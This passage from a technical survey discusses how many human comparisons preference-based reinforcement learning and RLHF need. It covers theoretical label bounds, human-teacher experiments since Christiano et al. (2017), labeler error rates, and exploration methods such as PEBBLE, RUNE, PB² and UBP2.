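Informally, the coverage coefficient is the number of responses one has to draw from the reference model before a good one turns up. Suppose one prompt has a good answer worth 1 and bad answers worth 0, the reference model gives the good answer 1% of the time, and β = 0.2. The exponential factor is $e^5$, or 148, so the target gives the good answer with probability 1.48/(1.48 + 0.99), or 60%. The coefficient is 0.60/0.01 = 60. If the reference model gave the good answer 20% of the time, the coefficient would be 4.9.

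The coefficient can never exceed $e^{R/\beta}$, where R is the range of the rewards, but this cap can be misleading. If the good answer has a probability of one in a million, C_cov in the example is only 148, because the penalty keeps the target so close to the reference that it almost never gives the good answer either. With β = 0.05, the target gives the good answer 99.8% of the time, and the coefficient is about a million. Similarly, in the ten-choice task from the previous section, if the target always chooses correctly, a random policy has a coefficient of 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576, while a policy that makes each choice correctly 90% of the time has a coefficient of 2.9.

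Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, by treating β log(π/π_ref) as the reward. In online DPO, the current model writes two responses, the teacher compares them, and the model updates. Exploration is passive because it is limited to the responses the model happens to produce. Xie and colleagues proved in 2024 that online DPO can need as many labels as the smaller of C_cov and $e^{R/\beta}$.

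They also proposed exploratory preference optimization (XPO), which adds one term to the training objective. Among reward functions that fit the answers about equally well, this term favors those that give some response a high score. The model then tries that response, and the teacher's answer confirms or corrects the score. Foster and colleagues report that XPO needs about d²/ε² labels, regardless of coverage.

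### Large reward gaps

That d²/ε² applies to a learner that sees numerical rewards, and a second factor appears when the learner sees only comparisons. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, quote XPO's regret after T comparisons as $R e^{2R}\sqrt{C_\infty T}$, where C_∞ is a worst-case measure of coverage over all the policies considered. Solving for the T at which the average regret falls to ε gives $R^2 e^{4R} C_\infty/\epsilon^2$.

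Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential scaling to the choice of opponent. Suppose the reference model writes a response with a reward of 0, and the learner has to find out whether its own responses have a reward of 8 or 10. Against the reference, a response with a reward of 8 wins 99.97% of the time and one with a reward of 10 wins 99.995% of the time, so telling them apart takes a huge number of comparisons. Against an opponent with a reward of 8, the win rates are 50% and 88%, and a few dozen comparisons are enough.

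Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore keeps replacing the opponent. It trains for a number of rounds against a fixed opponent, using an exploration bonus based on the predicted win rate instead of the predicted reward. The resulting policy becomes the opponent for the next stage. Even against a weak opponent, each stage gains at least a constant amount of reward, so about R_max stages are enough, where R_max is the range of the rewards. The total number of comparisons is

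$$\tilde O\left(\frac{d\, R_{\max}^7 \log|\mathcal R|}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. The seventh power is steep, but at R_max = 10 it comes to 10 million, while $R^2e^{4R}$ is about 2 × 10¹⁹. The proof assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, that the true reward is among the candidates, and that the KL penalty is very weak.

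Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a reward model instead of human labelers. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for online DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark that adjusts for response length, their scores were 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1, respectively. The held-out differences are too small to credit to exploration without repeated runs, and the version they trained omits part of the bonus to save computation. A separate test supports the argument about opponents more directly. The rewards of the trained model's responses barely changed between the second and third rounds when one response in every pair came from the initial model, but continued to improve when both came from the current model.

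### Labels or computation

Does a poor starting model raise the number of labels, the amount of computation, or both? Foster and colleagues count the two separately. T_data is the number of responses that get feedback, and T_comp is the number of responses the algorithm draws from the model, whether or not anyone judges them. Their theorem is that every algorithm in their framework needs

$$T_{\text{comp}} \gtrsim \min\{C_{\text{cov}},\, e^{R/\beta}\}$$

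in the worst case. So poor coverage always raises computation. It raises the number of labels only for algorithms that explore passively, such as online DPO. They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that draws many responses from the base model to narrow the search and asks for feedback on only a few. Its label count doesn't depend on coverage, while its computation grows as a polynomial in C_cov.

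*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites the same theorem as proof that any learner, online or offline, needs roughly C_cov samples. That is correct if "samples" means draws from the model, but not if it means labels.

The separation also depends on the features. If the teacher in the ten-choice task gives credit for each correct choice, forty features, one for each action at each step, can describe the reward, and a learner could work out the best sequence from runs that contain only parts of it. If only the complete sequence earns anything, those forty features can't describe the reward. The learner needs a separate feature for each of the 1,048,576 sequences, so d is over a million and a bound of d² labels is too large to help.

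Exploring one step at a time can reduce the computation as well. Under further assumptions, Foster and colleagues replace the coverage of whole responses with coverage per token. For a random policy in the ten-choice task, the ratio would be 4 at each step instead of about a million for the whole sequence. The learner must be able to return to any point it has already reached and try again, which is easy with text and in many simulators but hard with a physical robot.

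### Coverage that improves during training

The coverage coefficient describes the starting model, but the model that produces the responses keeps changing during online training. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, a policy whose value is close to the optimum's must also cover the optimum well. This fails without the penalty, because a policy that always picks the second-best option may lose almost no reward while giving the best option zero probability. The guarantee is loose because it contains a factor of about $e^{2R/\beta}$. For R = 1 and β = 0.2, it only ensures that a policy within 0.01 of the optimum has an average-case coverage coefficient below about 1,100.

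Kim and colleagues analyze how coverage changes between rounds of online DPO with no exploration bonus. Their coverage coefficient, C, compares the spread of features in the sampled responses with the spread under the target policy, taking the worst case over policies within a distance R of the target. If the first batch contains more than roughly C comparisons, the updated model is closer to the target and covers it better. The next batch of the same size is then more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

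A learner that only compares responses from the initial model needs about C/ε² comparisons to bring the policy's parameters within ε of the target. The online learner needs the larger of R²/ε² and C·ln(R/ε). With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the first learner needs a million comparisons and the online learner about 39,000. The online learner must still collect the full first batch, so any method that explores passively still needs many comparisons when the initial model's coverage is very poor.

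They can avoid even that by drawing half of each batch from a fixed set of prompts and responses, chosen before training by experimental design. Two rounds of about dR²/ε² comparisons are then enough. This works because a language-model trainer can show the teacher any text. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that a robot, by contrast, has to reach a state before anyone can compare clips of it.

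### What the proofs assume

Several of these algorithms assume an ideal planner. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, for example, assume a reinforcement learning method that finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward they give it. For a robot that has never stood up, finding such a policy would require solving most of the exploration problem. Their experiment used PPO, a standard algorithm without this guarantee, and they list the planner among the open problems.

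Most of the proofs also assume that the reward is linear in features the learner knows beforehand, whereas a neural reward model has to learn its features from the same few comparisons. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) assumes only that rewards and dynamics are smooth, and shows that one label per episode still leads to the optimal policy in the long run. Without the linear assumption, however, the guaranteed rate is much slower. With √T regret, halving the average loss takes 4 times as many labels. Under the paper's bound, with a typical degree of smoothness (ν = 5/2), it takes about 33 times as many when states and actions together have 2 dimensions, and about a billion times as many when they have 10. These are upper limits, and a real task may be much easier, but a simulated walking robot has dozens of dimensions.

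The assumption about the teacher may be the hardest to replace. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learner doesn't know the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities, it may be unable to identify the best policy, however many answers it collects. Suppose outcome A has a reward of 1, outcome C has a reward of 0, and a teacher prefers A to B 70% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and A to C 80% of the time. These preferences fit a curve that gives B a reward of 0.4 and another that gives it 0.3 equally well. The agent has to choose between an action that always leads to B and one that leads to A 35% of the time and to C otherwise, for an average reward of 0.35. The action that leads to B is better under the first curve but worse under the second.

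A teacher who never makes mistakes leaves the learner in the same position, because the size of a gap has no effect on the answers. Such a teacher also breaks the assumption that the curve has a slope everywhere, so the bounds that contain κ don't apply to experiments with an error-free simulated teacher.

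## Experiments with human teachers starting from a random policy

Christiano and colleagues had none of these guarantees. Their agents started from random weights, their reward models had to learn their own features, and most of their teachers were contractors comparing video clips. They still needed only a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons per task, and later methods try to use fewer.

### The label budgets

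For each of eight simulated robot tasks, such as hopping forward or keeping a pendulum upright, the teacher read one or two sentences about the goal and answered 700 comparisons. At three to five seconds each, that is 35 to 58 minutes. Each of the seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, or about five hours.

Much of the early labeling was of clips from an untrained network. These clips accounted for 175 of the 700 labels (25%) on the robot tasks and the first 500 labels (9%) on Atari. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for 200 passes over those labels before the agent began to learn. They wanted to reduce the risk that the agent would settle into a bad policy while the reward model was still inaccurate. They then requested labels at a falling rate, which roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled. This schedule is a compromise, because the reward model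 has to be good from the start but also needs labels for states that the agent reaches only later.

They also removed a hint about the goal from several robot tasks. In the standard versions, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which lets the agent learn something about the goal without ever seeing a reward. They made all episodes the same length and replaced the early ending with a penalty, so the agent had to learn about falling from the comparisons. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives another reason for fixed lengths. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward, and if episodes can end early, that zero point may affect whether the agent tries to finish the task or avoid finishing it.

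With 700 labels, the robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. In the Atari games Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 answers from a simulated teacher were enough to match or come close to ordinary reinforcement learning, but in Breakout and Space Invaders the agents improved a great deal and never matched it.

The same method also worked for behaviors with no ready-made reward. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to backflip repeatedly from 900 comparisons in under an hour. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300. The backflip became a standard demonstration, and PEBBLE later needed only 50 comparisons for it.

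### People against a program

Christiano and colleagues ran the same tasks with an error-free simulated teacher. On the robot tasks, human answers were between half as useful as simulated ones and equally useful, so in the worst case 700 human answers were as useful as 350 simulated ones. On Atari, 5,500 human answers often worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones.

Mislabeling alone could produce a gap of that size. At the error rates that Ibarz and colleagues observed in their later Atari study, an answer carries at most 0.53 to 0.71 bits, and the ratio of 3,300 to 5,500 is 0.6, which falls within that range. The match may be a coincidence, since Christiano and colleagues also suspected other causes. Contractors labeling the same run may have had different standards, and their uneven labeling rates could have concentrated the labels on a narrow part of the agent's behavior. The Hopper's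 progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the labeling schedule.

People did clearly better than the program on the Ant task, in which a four-legged robot has to walk. Their instructions ranked standing upright above speed. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it guided learning less well. The people's advantage probably came more from this ranking than from any skill at watching robots, and a program following the same rule might have done equally well.

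In Enduro, human teachers did better than the simulated teacher because they gave partial credit for nearly passing a car, whereas the simulated teacher counted only the game's score.

In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colors, human labels worked less well than simulated ones. With human labels, the agent never learned to beat the first level. With simulated labels, it eventually performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the 1.7-second clips were too confusing for people to judge. Simulated labels are computed from the game's score, so confusing clips don't affect them. This looks like a case of what Xing calls "hard because hidden", where the clips differ in quality but people can't see the difference.

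### Labels gathered only at the start

An experiment by Christiano and colleagues separates the effect of the number of labels from the effect of their timing. The agents received all their comparisons at the beginning of training and none afterward. They did poorly, even though the simulated teacher made no mistakes and answered 700 questions per robot task and 5,000 per Atari game.

Their explanation is that the agent's behavior moves away from the states in the labeled clips. The reward model then captures only part of the true reward, and the agent maximizes that part. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but never to score, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The likely reason is that an untrained agent misses constantly and hardly ever wins a point, so early clips contain far more evidence that missing is bad than that scoring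 is good.

The result fits the calculations for missing states, where more answers about the wrong clips don't help. Noise can't explain it because the teacher was perfect, and the number of labels can't either, because about the same number worked much better when spread over the run. The algorithm of Zhan and colleagues also sends all its questions together, but it explores thoroughly first, so this result doesn't count against it.

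On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues also replaced clips with single time steps and found that they would have needed many more comparisons for the same result. In another test, the simulated teacher reported each clip's total reward as a number. Comparisons worked much better than these numbers on the robot tasks, even though a number carries more information than a choice. Reward totals there vary widely in scale, which makes them hard for a network to predict. On Atari, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

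### Why a few hundred labels were enough

The earlier calculations predict trouble when the clips are nearly equal or when no clip contains the states that matter. The robot tasks mostly avoid both problems because random torques shift the body a little to the left or right in almost every clip, so most pairs differ in what the teacher cares about.

The rewards are also simple, since each is a second-degree polynomial in the agent's observations and actions. Hopper has 14 of these variables, so a general polynomial of this kind has 119 coefficients, excluding the constant, which comparisons can't determine. Half-Cheetah has 23 variables and therefore 299 coefficients. Both counts are lower than the 700 comparisons. They are only a rough guide, because the reward model was a small neural network with no built-in restriction to this form, but they are far smaller than the million unknowns of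 the ten-choice task.

The one-weight example gives a rough idea of what the first 175 answers could achieve. If random clips differ by only 0.1, the standard error after 175 answers is 1.5, which is too large to be useful when the true weight is 1. If they differ by 0.5, the standard error is 0.31, which is small enough to show that moving right is good and roughly how good. The agent then moves right more often, later clips differ more, and the remaining 525 answers can refine the estimate.

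A learned reward can be easier to learn from than the true one. With 1,400 simulated labels, the robots did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the reward model also rewarded behavior that usually comes just before a high reward.

Some states are missing in the same study, even on an easy task. The contractors' instructions for the pendulum include a warning to expect many ties in which the pendulum has already fallen.

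### How often people get it wrong

Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. Later studies measured the errors. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning taught Hopper to move to the right in seven three-minute rounds. When they made ordinary comparisons, 12.8% of their answers contradicted the true reward. The same people used another interface to compare groups of similar clips. It produced 87% more preferences in the same time because one answer covers several pairs, and 10.8% of those preferences were wrong. Agents trained on the group comparisons earned 61% more reward on average, but the sample was too small for statistical significance.

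The study also reports that most early clips, which come from a random policy, show the robot falling down. If people label only obvious comparisons, such as standing against lying on the ground, the robot learns to stand still. They also need to label less obvious ones, such as crawling forward against lying still.

Errors are most common when two clips are close in quality. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) labeled 60 pairs at each of several differences in true reward, and their labels agreed with the true reward less often as the difference shrank. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in which five participants answered the same 105 questions. Each question asked which of two clips came closer to a reference video of a four-legged robot standing at the right height with a level body. When the two clips were about equally far from the reference,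 participants chose "Can't decide" around 60% of the time. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time, even on the closest pairs.

All participants could decide between two clips every time only when the difference was large, above about 0.4 on the scale that Kadokawa and colleagues use. The largest difference that their clips allowed was 0.57. A difference of 0.42 separates a robot with perfect posture from one that stands 16 centimeters too low and leans by 4 degrees. Participants also had two advantages that teachers starting from a random policy lack. The clips came from trained policies that walked steadily, and participants knew exactly which two features to look at.

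*CLARIFY* (2025) comes closer to the conditions of a real training run. People compared pairs of clips of a simulated walker and could skip any pair they found unclear. The algorithm chose the pairs in one of two ways. When it picked the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, people answered 53% of the questions, and 67% of their answers agreed with the true reward. When it looked for pairs that people could tell apart, they answered 63% of the questions, and 87% of their answers agreed with the true reward. With 100 labels per run, the second method also produced the better walker, with an average return of 421 against 266. By the entropy formula, and ignoring any information in the skips, a question carried about 0.04 bits under the first method and about 0.28 under the second. Each method had only three runs, so the ratio between these two estimates is uncertain, but even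 0.28 bits is well below the one bit that an error-free teacher could provide.

### How long an answer takes

White, Wu and colleagues (2023) came closest to repeating the 2017 experiments with newcomers, in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They recruited 20 people and used the same kinds of clip, networks and settings as Christiano and colleagues. Each participant spent 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips and another 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad. Participants made 8.7 comparisons a minute, or one every 6.9 seconds, which is nearly twice as long as the contractors took in 2017. Participants in Kadokawa and colleagues' test also needed about 7 seconds per comparison. At that pace, 700 comparisons take about 80 minutes and 5,500 take more than ten hours.

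Ratings were quicker, at 14 a minute. On Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, which White and colleagues attribute mainly to pairs of very similar clips. Similar clips therefore take longer to compare, and they also provide less information.

| Study | Who answered | Seconds per answer | Pairs without a choice | Choices that matched the true reward or target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
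| Christiano and colleagues | Mostly contractors | 3–5 | Not reported | Not reported |
| White and colleagues | 20 newcomers | 6.9 | Not reported | Not reported |
| *Interactive Groupwise Comparison* | 10 practitioners | Not reported | Not reported | 87% |
| Kadokawa and colleagues, closest pairs | 5 participants | About 7 on average | About 60% | Over 80% |
| *CLARIFY*, pairs chosen by disagreement | The researchers | Not reported | 47% | 67% |
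| *CLARIFY*, pairs chosen for clarity | The researchers | Not reported | 37% | 87% |

Longer clips can be easier to judge, but they take longer to watch. The one- to two-second clips that Christiano and colleagues chose may not suit every task. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), in which people rated single clips of Hopper and a robot arm, found 50 steps too short to assess the behavior and allowed up to 200. It limited the length because much longer clips make it harder to learn which part of the behavior earned the rating.

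Instructions can help people compare incoherent clips. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people taught a cart to swing up a pole and balance it. Their instructions were to prefer the clip with the higher pole, even if the agent behaved badly in both. A rule like this turns many would-be ties into useful answers, but the researchers have then supplied some of the knowledge of what partial progress looks like, which the label count doesn't include.

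### When a wrong answer isn't a mistake

All these error rates treat the task's programmed reward as the correct answer, but people may reasonably judge by something else. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car heads straight for a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash; in the other, it escapes an almost certain crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second. A simulated teacher that adds up rewards would pick the first, and an experimenter who relies on the programmed reward would count the human answer as an error.

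*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports something similar from an experiment with five volunteers. In some pairs, most of them preferred the clip with the lower true reward because the robot in the higher-reward clip looked clumsy or took an indirect route. However, the screen showed each clip's true total reward above the video as a guide for doubtful cases. It is informative that the volunteers were willing to overrule this number, but we can't tell from their answers how accurately people judge clips without it.

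### Single runs and researchers as teachers

The 2017 results with human teachers come from one run per task, whereas each simulated result is an average of three or five. A single successful run shows that the method can work but gives very little information about how often it does, because at the usual 95% level it rules out only success rates below 5%. Small differences between the human and simulated curves could easily be due to chance. The Ant result is somewhat more reliable because there is a plausible reason for it, but it also comes from a single run.

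Christiano and colleagues answered the questions themselves for two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, and for all three novel behaviors, including the backflip. People who built the system know what the agent can learn, which early movements are promising and how the algorithm uses an answer. The results of White and colleagues suggest that this knowledge matters. On Cheetah and Swimmer, an agent taught by one of the researchers did better than the average of the agents taught by seven newcomers, although this was again a single run for each task and type of feedback. Some newcomers' agents did very badly on Cheetah, perhaps because the participants hadn't understood the task. The backflip also worked with newcomers as teachers, but the published videos show only the best of six participants' agents, so we can't tell from them how many of the six succeeded.

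Researchers still often act as the teachers, and they sometimes give very few labels. In *STAIR* (2025), they gave 20 comparisons per task in one test and 50 answers of another kind per task in a second. Mu and colleagues and the *CLARIFY* team also labeled their own clips. Such answers can show whether two clips look different to a careful observer, but they are weak evidence about the labels an ordinary user would need. A researcher who can guess which algorithm produced a pair may also unintentionally favor it.

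*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected crowd-sourced labels for 30 datasets of recorded behavior and filtered the answers twice to remove unreliable ones. A label budget that counts only the answers that were kept would understate the human work.

Even a small study can prevent teachers from favoring one algorithm. In *RIME* (2024), five people each taught two agents at once, one using the new algorithm and one using PEBBLE. The program mixed the two agents' clips so that the teacher didn't know which agent a question came from. Each person's answers trained only that person's pair of agents.

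## Simulated-teacher experiments on exploring before asking

An agent can explore before anyone answers a comparison, so that the first clips show more than random twitching. PEBBLE is the best-known algorithm that does this. Lee and colleagues call the phase unsupervised pretraining because the agent practices without labels or a task reward. Most of the evidence on this phase comes from simulated teachers, because having a program answer the questions makes it practical to repeat a run five or ten times.

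### A reward for unfamiliar states

During pretraining, the agent learns to spread its visits over as many different states as possible. The measure of spread is the entropy of the states it visits:

$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s)}[\log p(s)]$$

Here p(s) is the fraction of time the agent spends in state s. For an agent that moves among four rooms, the entropy is 1.39 if it spends equal time in each, and 0.17 if it spends 97% of its time in one room and 1% in each of the others.

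A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so it almost never visits exactly the same state twice, and there are no visit counts to work with. PEBBLE estimates p(s) from distances instead. Take one of the N stored states and draw a ball around it that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbor. The ball holds k of the N states, so the density there is roughly k/N divided by the ball's volume. If a state consists of q measurements, the volume grows as the distance to the power q. That makes −log p(s) equal to q times the logarithm of the distance, plus a constant. Lee and colleagues drop the constants and use what remains as an intrinsic reward, meaning one that depends only on the agent's own experience:

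$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the k-th nearest neighbor of the current state in the replay buffer.

Suppose the only measurement is the robot's position, the buffer holds the positions 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5 meters, and k = 2. At 0.15 meters, the second-nearest stored position is 0.05 meters away, so the reward is log 0.05 = −3.0. At 1.0 meter, the second-nearest is 0.7 meters away and the reward is −0.36, so the agent learns to move into the gap between 0.3 and 1.5. Once the buffer also contains 0.95 and 1.05, the reward at 1.0 falls to −3.0, and other positions in the gap give higher rewards.

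PEBBLE trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm. SAC maximizes the sum of future rewards, so the agent learns to cross familiar states to reach unfamiliar ones, which random torques rarely achieve. The phase lasts 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes. It produces a buffer of varied experience for the first clips and a policy that already moves around when it starts learning the task. Researchers still use this approach. For example, the agent in *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several teachers with different objectives, begins with the same intrinsic reward.

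### PEBBLE's label counts

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with an error-free simulated teacher and ran each experiment ten times. Their baseline, Preference PPO, is the 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm, PPO. On three simulated robots that had to walk or run, PEBBLE received 400, 700 or 1,400 comparisons, and Preference PPO received 1,400 or 2,100. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons.

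PEBBLE also matched SAC on six robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or pressing a button, but with far more labels. Four tasks had budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons. The other two, opening a drawer and sweeping an object into place, had budgets of 25,000 or 50,000. At three to five seconds per answer, 50,000 comparisons would take a person 42 to 69 hours.

PEBBLE differs from the baseline in its pretraining, its reuse of relabeled experience, and its rule for choosing clips. Two further tests come closer to isolating the effect of pretraining. When Lee and colleagues added pretraining to Preference PPO, performance improved on the walker and the four-legged robot, but they reported no such gain for the cheetah. They also built up PEBBLE in stages on the four-legged robot, using 1,400 comparisons. Relabeling improved performance substantially, and then adding pretraining made the agent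 learn faster and perform better by the end of training.

They attribute this last gain to the teacher seeing more diverse behavior, which leads to a better reward model. But the agent also starts with a policy that can already move and a buffer of useful experience, and these could help even if the teacher's first clips were no better. To separate the two explanations, one could show the teacher the explorer's clips and then train a fresh agent from random weights.

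Pretraining could help more with a human teacher than these experiments suggest, because a person should find coherent movement easier to judge than twitching, while the simulated teacher judges both without error.

### Fifty comparisons for a backflip

Lee and colleagues also acted as teachers themselves, comparing one-second clips for at most an hour per behavior. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 comparisons, the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip with 50, and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. They used another 200 to teach a walker to use both legs, whereas training on the benchmark's own reward had produced a walker that got the maximum score while walking on one leg.

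It is tempting to set the 50 comparisons for a backflip beside the 900 that Christiano and colleagues needed, and conclude that exploration saves 94% of the labels. The two experiments differ in too many ways for that:

- The 2017 Hopper had to do one backflip after another and land upright each time, while the PEBBLE paper describes its behavior only as a backflip.
- The groups took their versions of the Hopper from different task collections and used different reinforcement learning algorithms, and PEBBLE added relabeling as well as pretraining.
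- Neither group scored the flips or looked for the smallest number of labels that would work.

In both cases the researchers were the teachers. A controlled test would have the same people teach the same flip with and without pretraining, at several feedback budgets.

Fifty comparisons provide at most 50 bits of information, far too little to describe how each joint should move. The agent has to find the movements by practice and needs the comparisons only to learn which kind of movement to practice. Very few comparisons can be enough for this if the agent already tips over backward now and then while exploring.

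### Bonuses for an uncertain reward model

PEBBLE stops seeking novelty once labeling begins. RUNE, the method that Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, propose, keeps exploring. It starts with 9,000 steps of PEBBLE's pretraining. It then trains three reward models on the same answers, from different random starting weights, and gives the agent a bonus wherever their scores disagree:

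$$r_t^{\text{total}} = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

Suppose the three models score one action at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and another at −0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. Both have a mean of 0.3, but the standard deviations are 0.08 and 0.33. With β₀ = 0.05, as in the experiments, the mean plus the bonus is 0.304 for the first action and 0.316 for the second, so the agent favors the action the models disagree about more. The bonus is small. It cannot exceed 0.05 because the models' scores lie between −1 and 1, and with ρ = 0.0001 it halves about every 7,000 training steps.

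Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on robot-arm tasks with an error-free teacher and five runs per setting. The table gives the average success rate at the end of training.

| Task | Full label budget | PEBBLE, full budget | PEBBLE, half budget | RUNE, half budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 1,000 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Close a window | 1,000 | 94% | 86% | 99% |
| Open a door | 4,000 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
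| Unlock a door | 5,000 | 66% | 64% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 10,000 | 98% | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep an object into place | 10,000 | 80% | 80% | 90% |

RUNE did at least as well on every task as PEBBLE did with twice as many labels. The gaps on individual tasks are less convincing. PEBBLE's 80% success rate on closing a door has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give, and one extra failure in five runs could easily be bad luck. The table also suggests that PEBBLE didn't need the 25,000 to 50,000 comparisons used in the original drawer experiment, since here it opened the drawer 94% of the time after 5,000 comparisons of longer clips.

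Liang and colleagues also tried three other bonuses during labeling, one for state entropy and two for transitions that the agent's model of its environment predicts badly or inconsistently. All three made PEBBLE learn faster, but RUNE learned fastest on each task. This favors exploration that depends on the teacher's answers over a general search for new states.

The RUNE paper reports that RUNE's reward models were also closer to the true reward. However, the comparison used states from a random policy, which the paper treats as broad coverage. The result may be a poor guide to the models' accuracy on the states that a skilled agent visits.

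### Several agents with different habits

A single agent tends to produce clips that resemble each other because it does whatever its current reward model favors. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, train three agents instead and ask the teacher to compare clips across them. All three share one reward model. One agent, called the anchor, simply maximizes that model's score. The other two also receive a diversity bonus:

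$$\lambda \log q(i \mid s)$$

where q(i|s) is the probability that a separate network, which tries to guess which agent visited state s, gives to agent i. If the network can't tell the three agents apart, q is 1/3 and its logarithm is −1.10. If it is 90% sure of the right agent, the logarithm is −0.11. Agents therefore earn more in places where the others don't go.

Two rules keep this search close to the task. An agent gets the bonus only while its return under the reward model is at least 90% of the anchor's. After each round of answers, both explorers become copies of the anchor and get no bonus for a while, so they can adapt to the new reward.

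Like PEBBLE, PB² begins with unsupervised exploration. Driss and colleagues tested it with very small label budgets on two tasks. In one, a point moves across an open square to a corner, and in the other it moves through a maze. The table below includes QPA, a single-agent method that compares only recent clips. Each return is an average of five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Comparisons | PB² | PEBBLE | RUNE | QPA |
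|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open square | 4 | −211 | −324 | −360 | −406 |
| Open square | 10 | −127 | −165 | −147 | −112 |
| Maze | 8 | 19 | 33 | 36 | 31 |
| Maze | 20 | 146 | 98 | 90 | 111 |

PB² did best in the square with 4 comparisons and in the maze with 20, but QPA beat it in the square with 10, and PB² came last in the maze with 8. The standard deviations are often as large as the differences between methods. The tasks are also very simple. The square has only two state variables, and the reward in the maze rises along the correct corridors, so a few answers can be enough to point the agent in the right direction.

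In a more informative experiment with a simulated walker, the teacher answered 100 comparisons and guessed at random whenever the returns of the two clips were within 10% of each other. Over ten runs, PB² reached a return of about 750, QPA about 400, and PEBBLE about 350. When the teacher made no mistakes, PB² and QPA performed about equally well. PB²'s more diverse clips seem to have helped mainly by giving the teacher pairs it could tell apart, which is no advantage when the teacher can tell any pair apart.

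Driss and colleagues also found a possible weakness in RUNE's approach. They replaced the diversity bonus with a separate reward model for each agent, trained in the usual way for an ensemble. The three models soon became very similar, and the agents did no better than QPA. If reward models trained on the same answers make similar predictions even for states that no clip has shown, a bonus for disagreement won't lead the agent to explore those states.

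### Planning toward the unknown

UBP2 explores by planning. It learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and uses it to imagine what would happen before the robot moves. At each step, the planner tries 512 sequences of 7 or 11 actions, keeps the best ones, and repeats this six times with new sequences similar to those. The score of a sequence of H actions is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left( \mu^r_t + \lambda_r \sigma^r_t + \lambda_d \sigma^d_t \right) + \gamma^H \left( \mu^q_H + \lambda_q \sigma^q_H \right)$$

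Here μʳ is the predicted reward and μ^q is the predicted return after the sequence ends. The σ terms measure uncertainty about the reward (r), the environment's response (d) and the later return (q). The algorithm adjusts the weights λ during training. The robot performs the first action of the best sequence, then the planner starts again.

Nabail and colleagues start with no recorded experience or pretrained models. They use no separate exploration phase, because the uncertainty terms make the agent explore from its first episode. When the label budget runs out, a learned policy replaces the planner.

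On ten robot-arm tasks with 500 to 10,000 simulated labels each, UBP2 had an average success rate of 76%, compared with 61% for RUNE and 63% for the same planner without the uncertainty terms and with a simpler method of choosing clips. These figures are averages over a million training steps, so agents that succeed early score higher. They show that UBP2 needs fewer environment steps for a given number of labels, but not that it needs fewer labels. The largest gain over RUNE was on opening a drawer, at 78% against 36%. RUNE was slightly better at pressing the button on a coffee machine, and UBP2 averaged only 30% on a hammering task despite having 10,000 labels.

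Nabail and colleagues also removed one component at a time. Removing uncertainty about the reward barely changed the average, from 76.1% to 75.5%, while removing uncertainty about the environment's response lowered it to 69.8%. RUNE relies entirely on uncertainty about the reward, so its success may not carry over to agents that plan. These tests used five runs per task, and results improved on some tasks and worsened on others.

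### New states that don't matter

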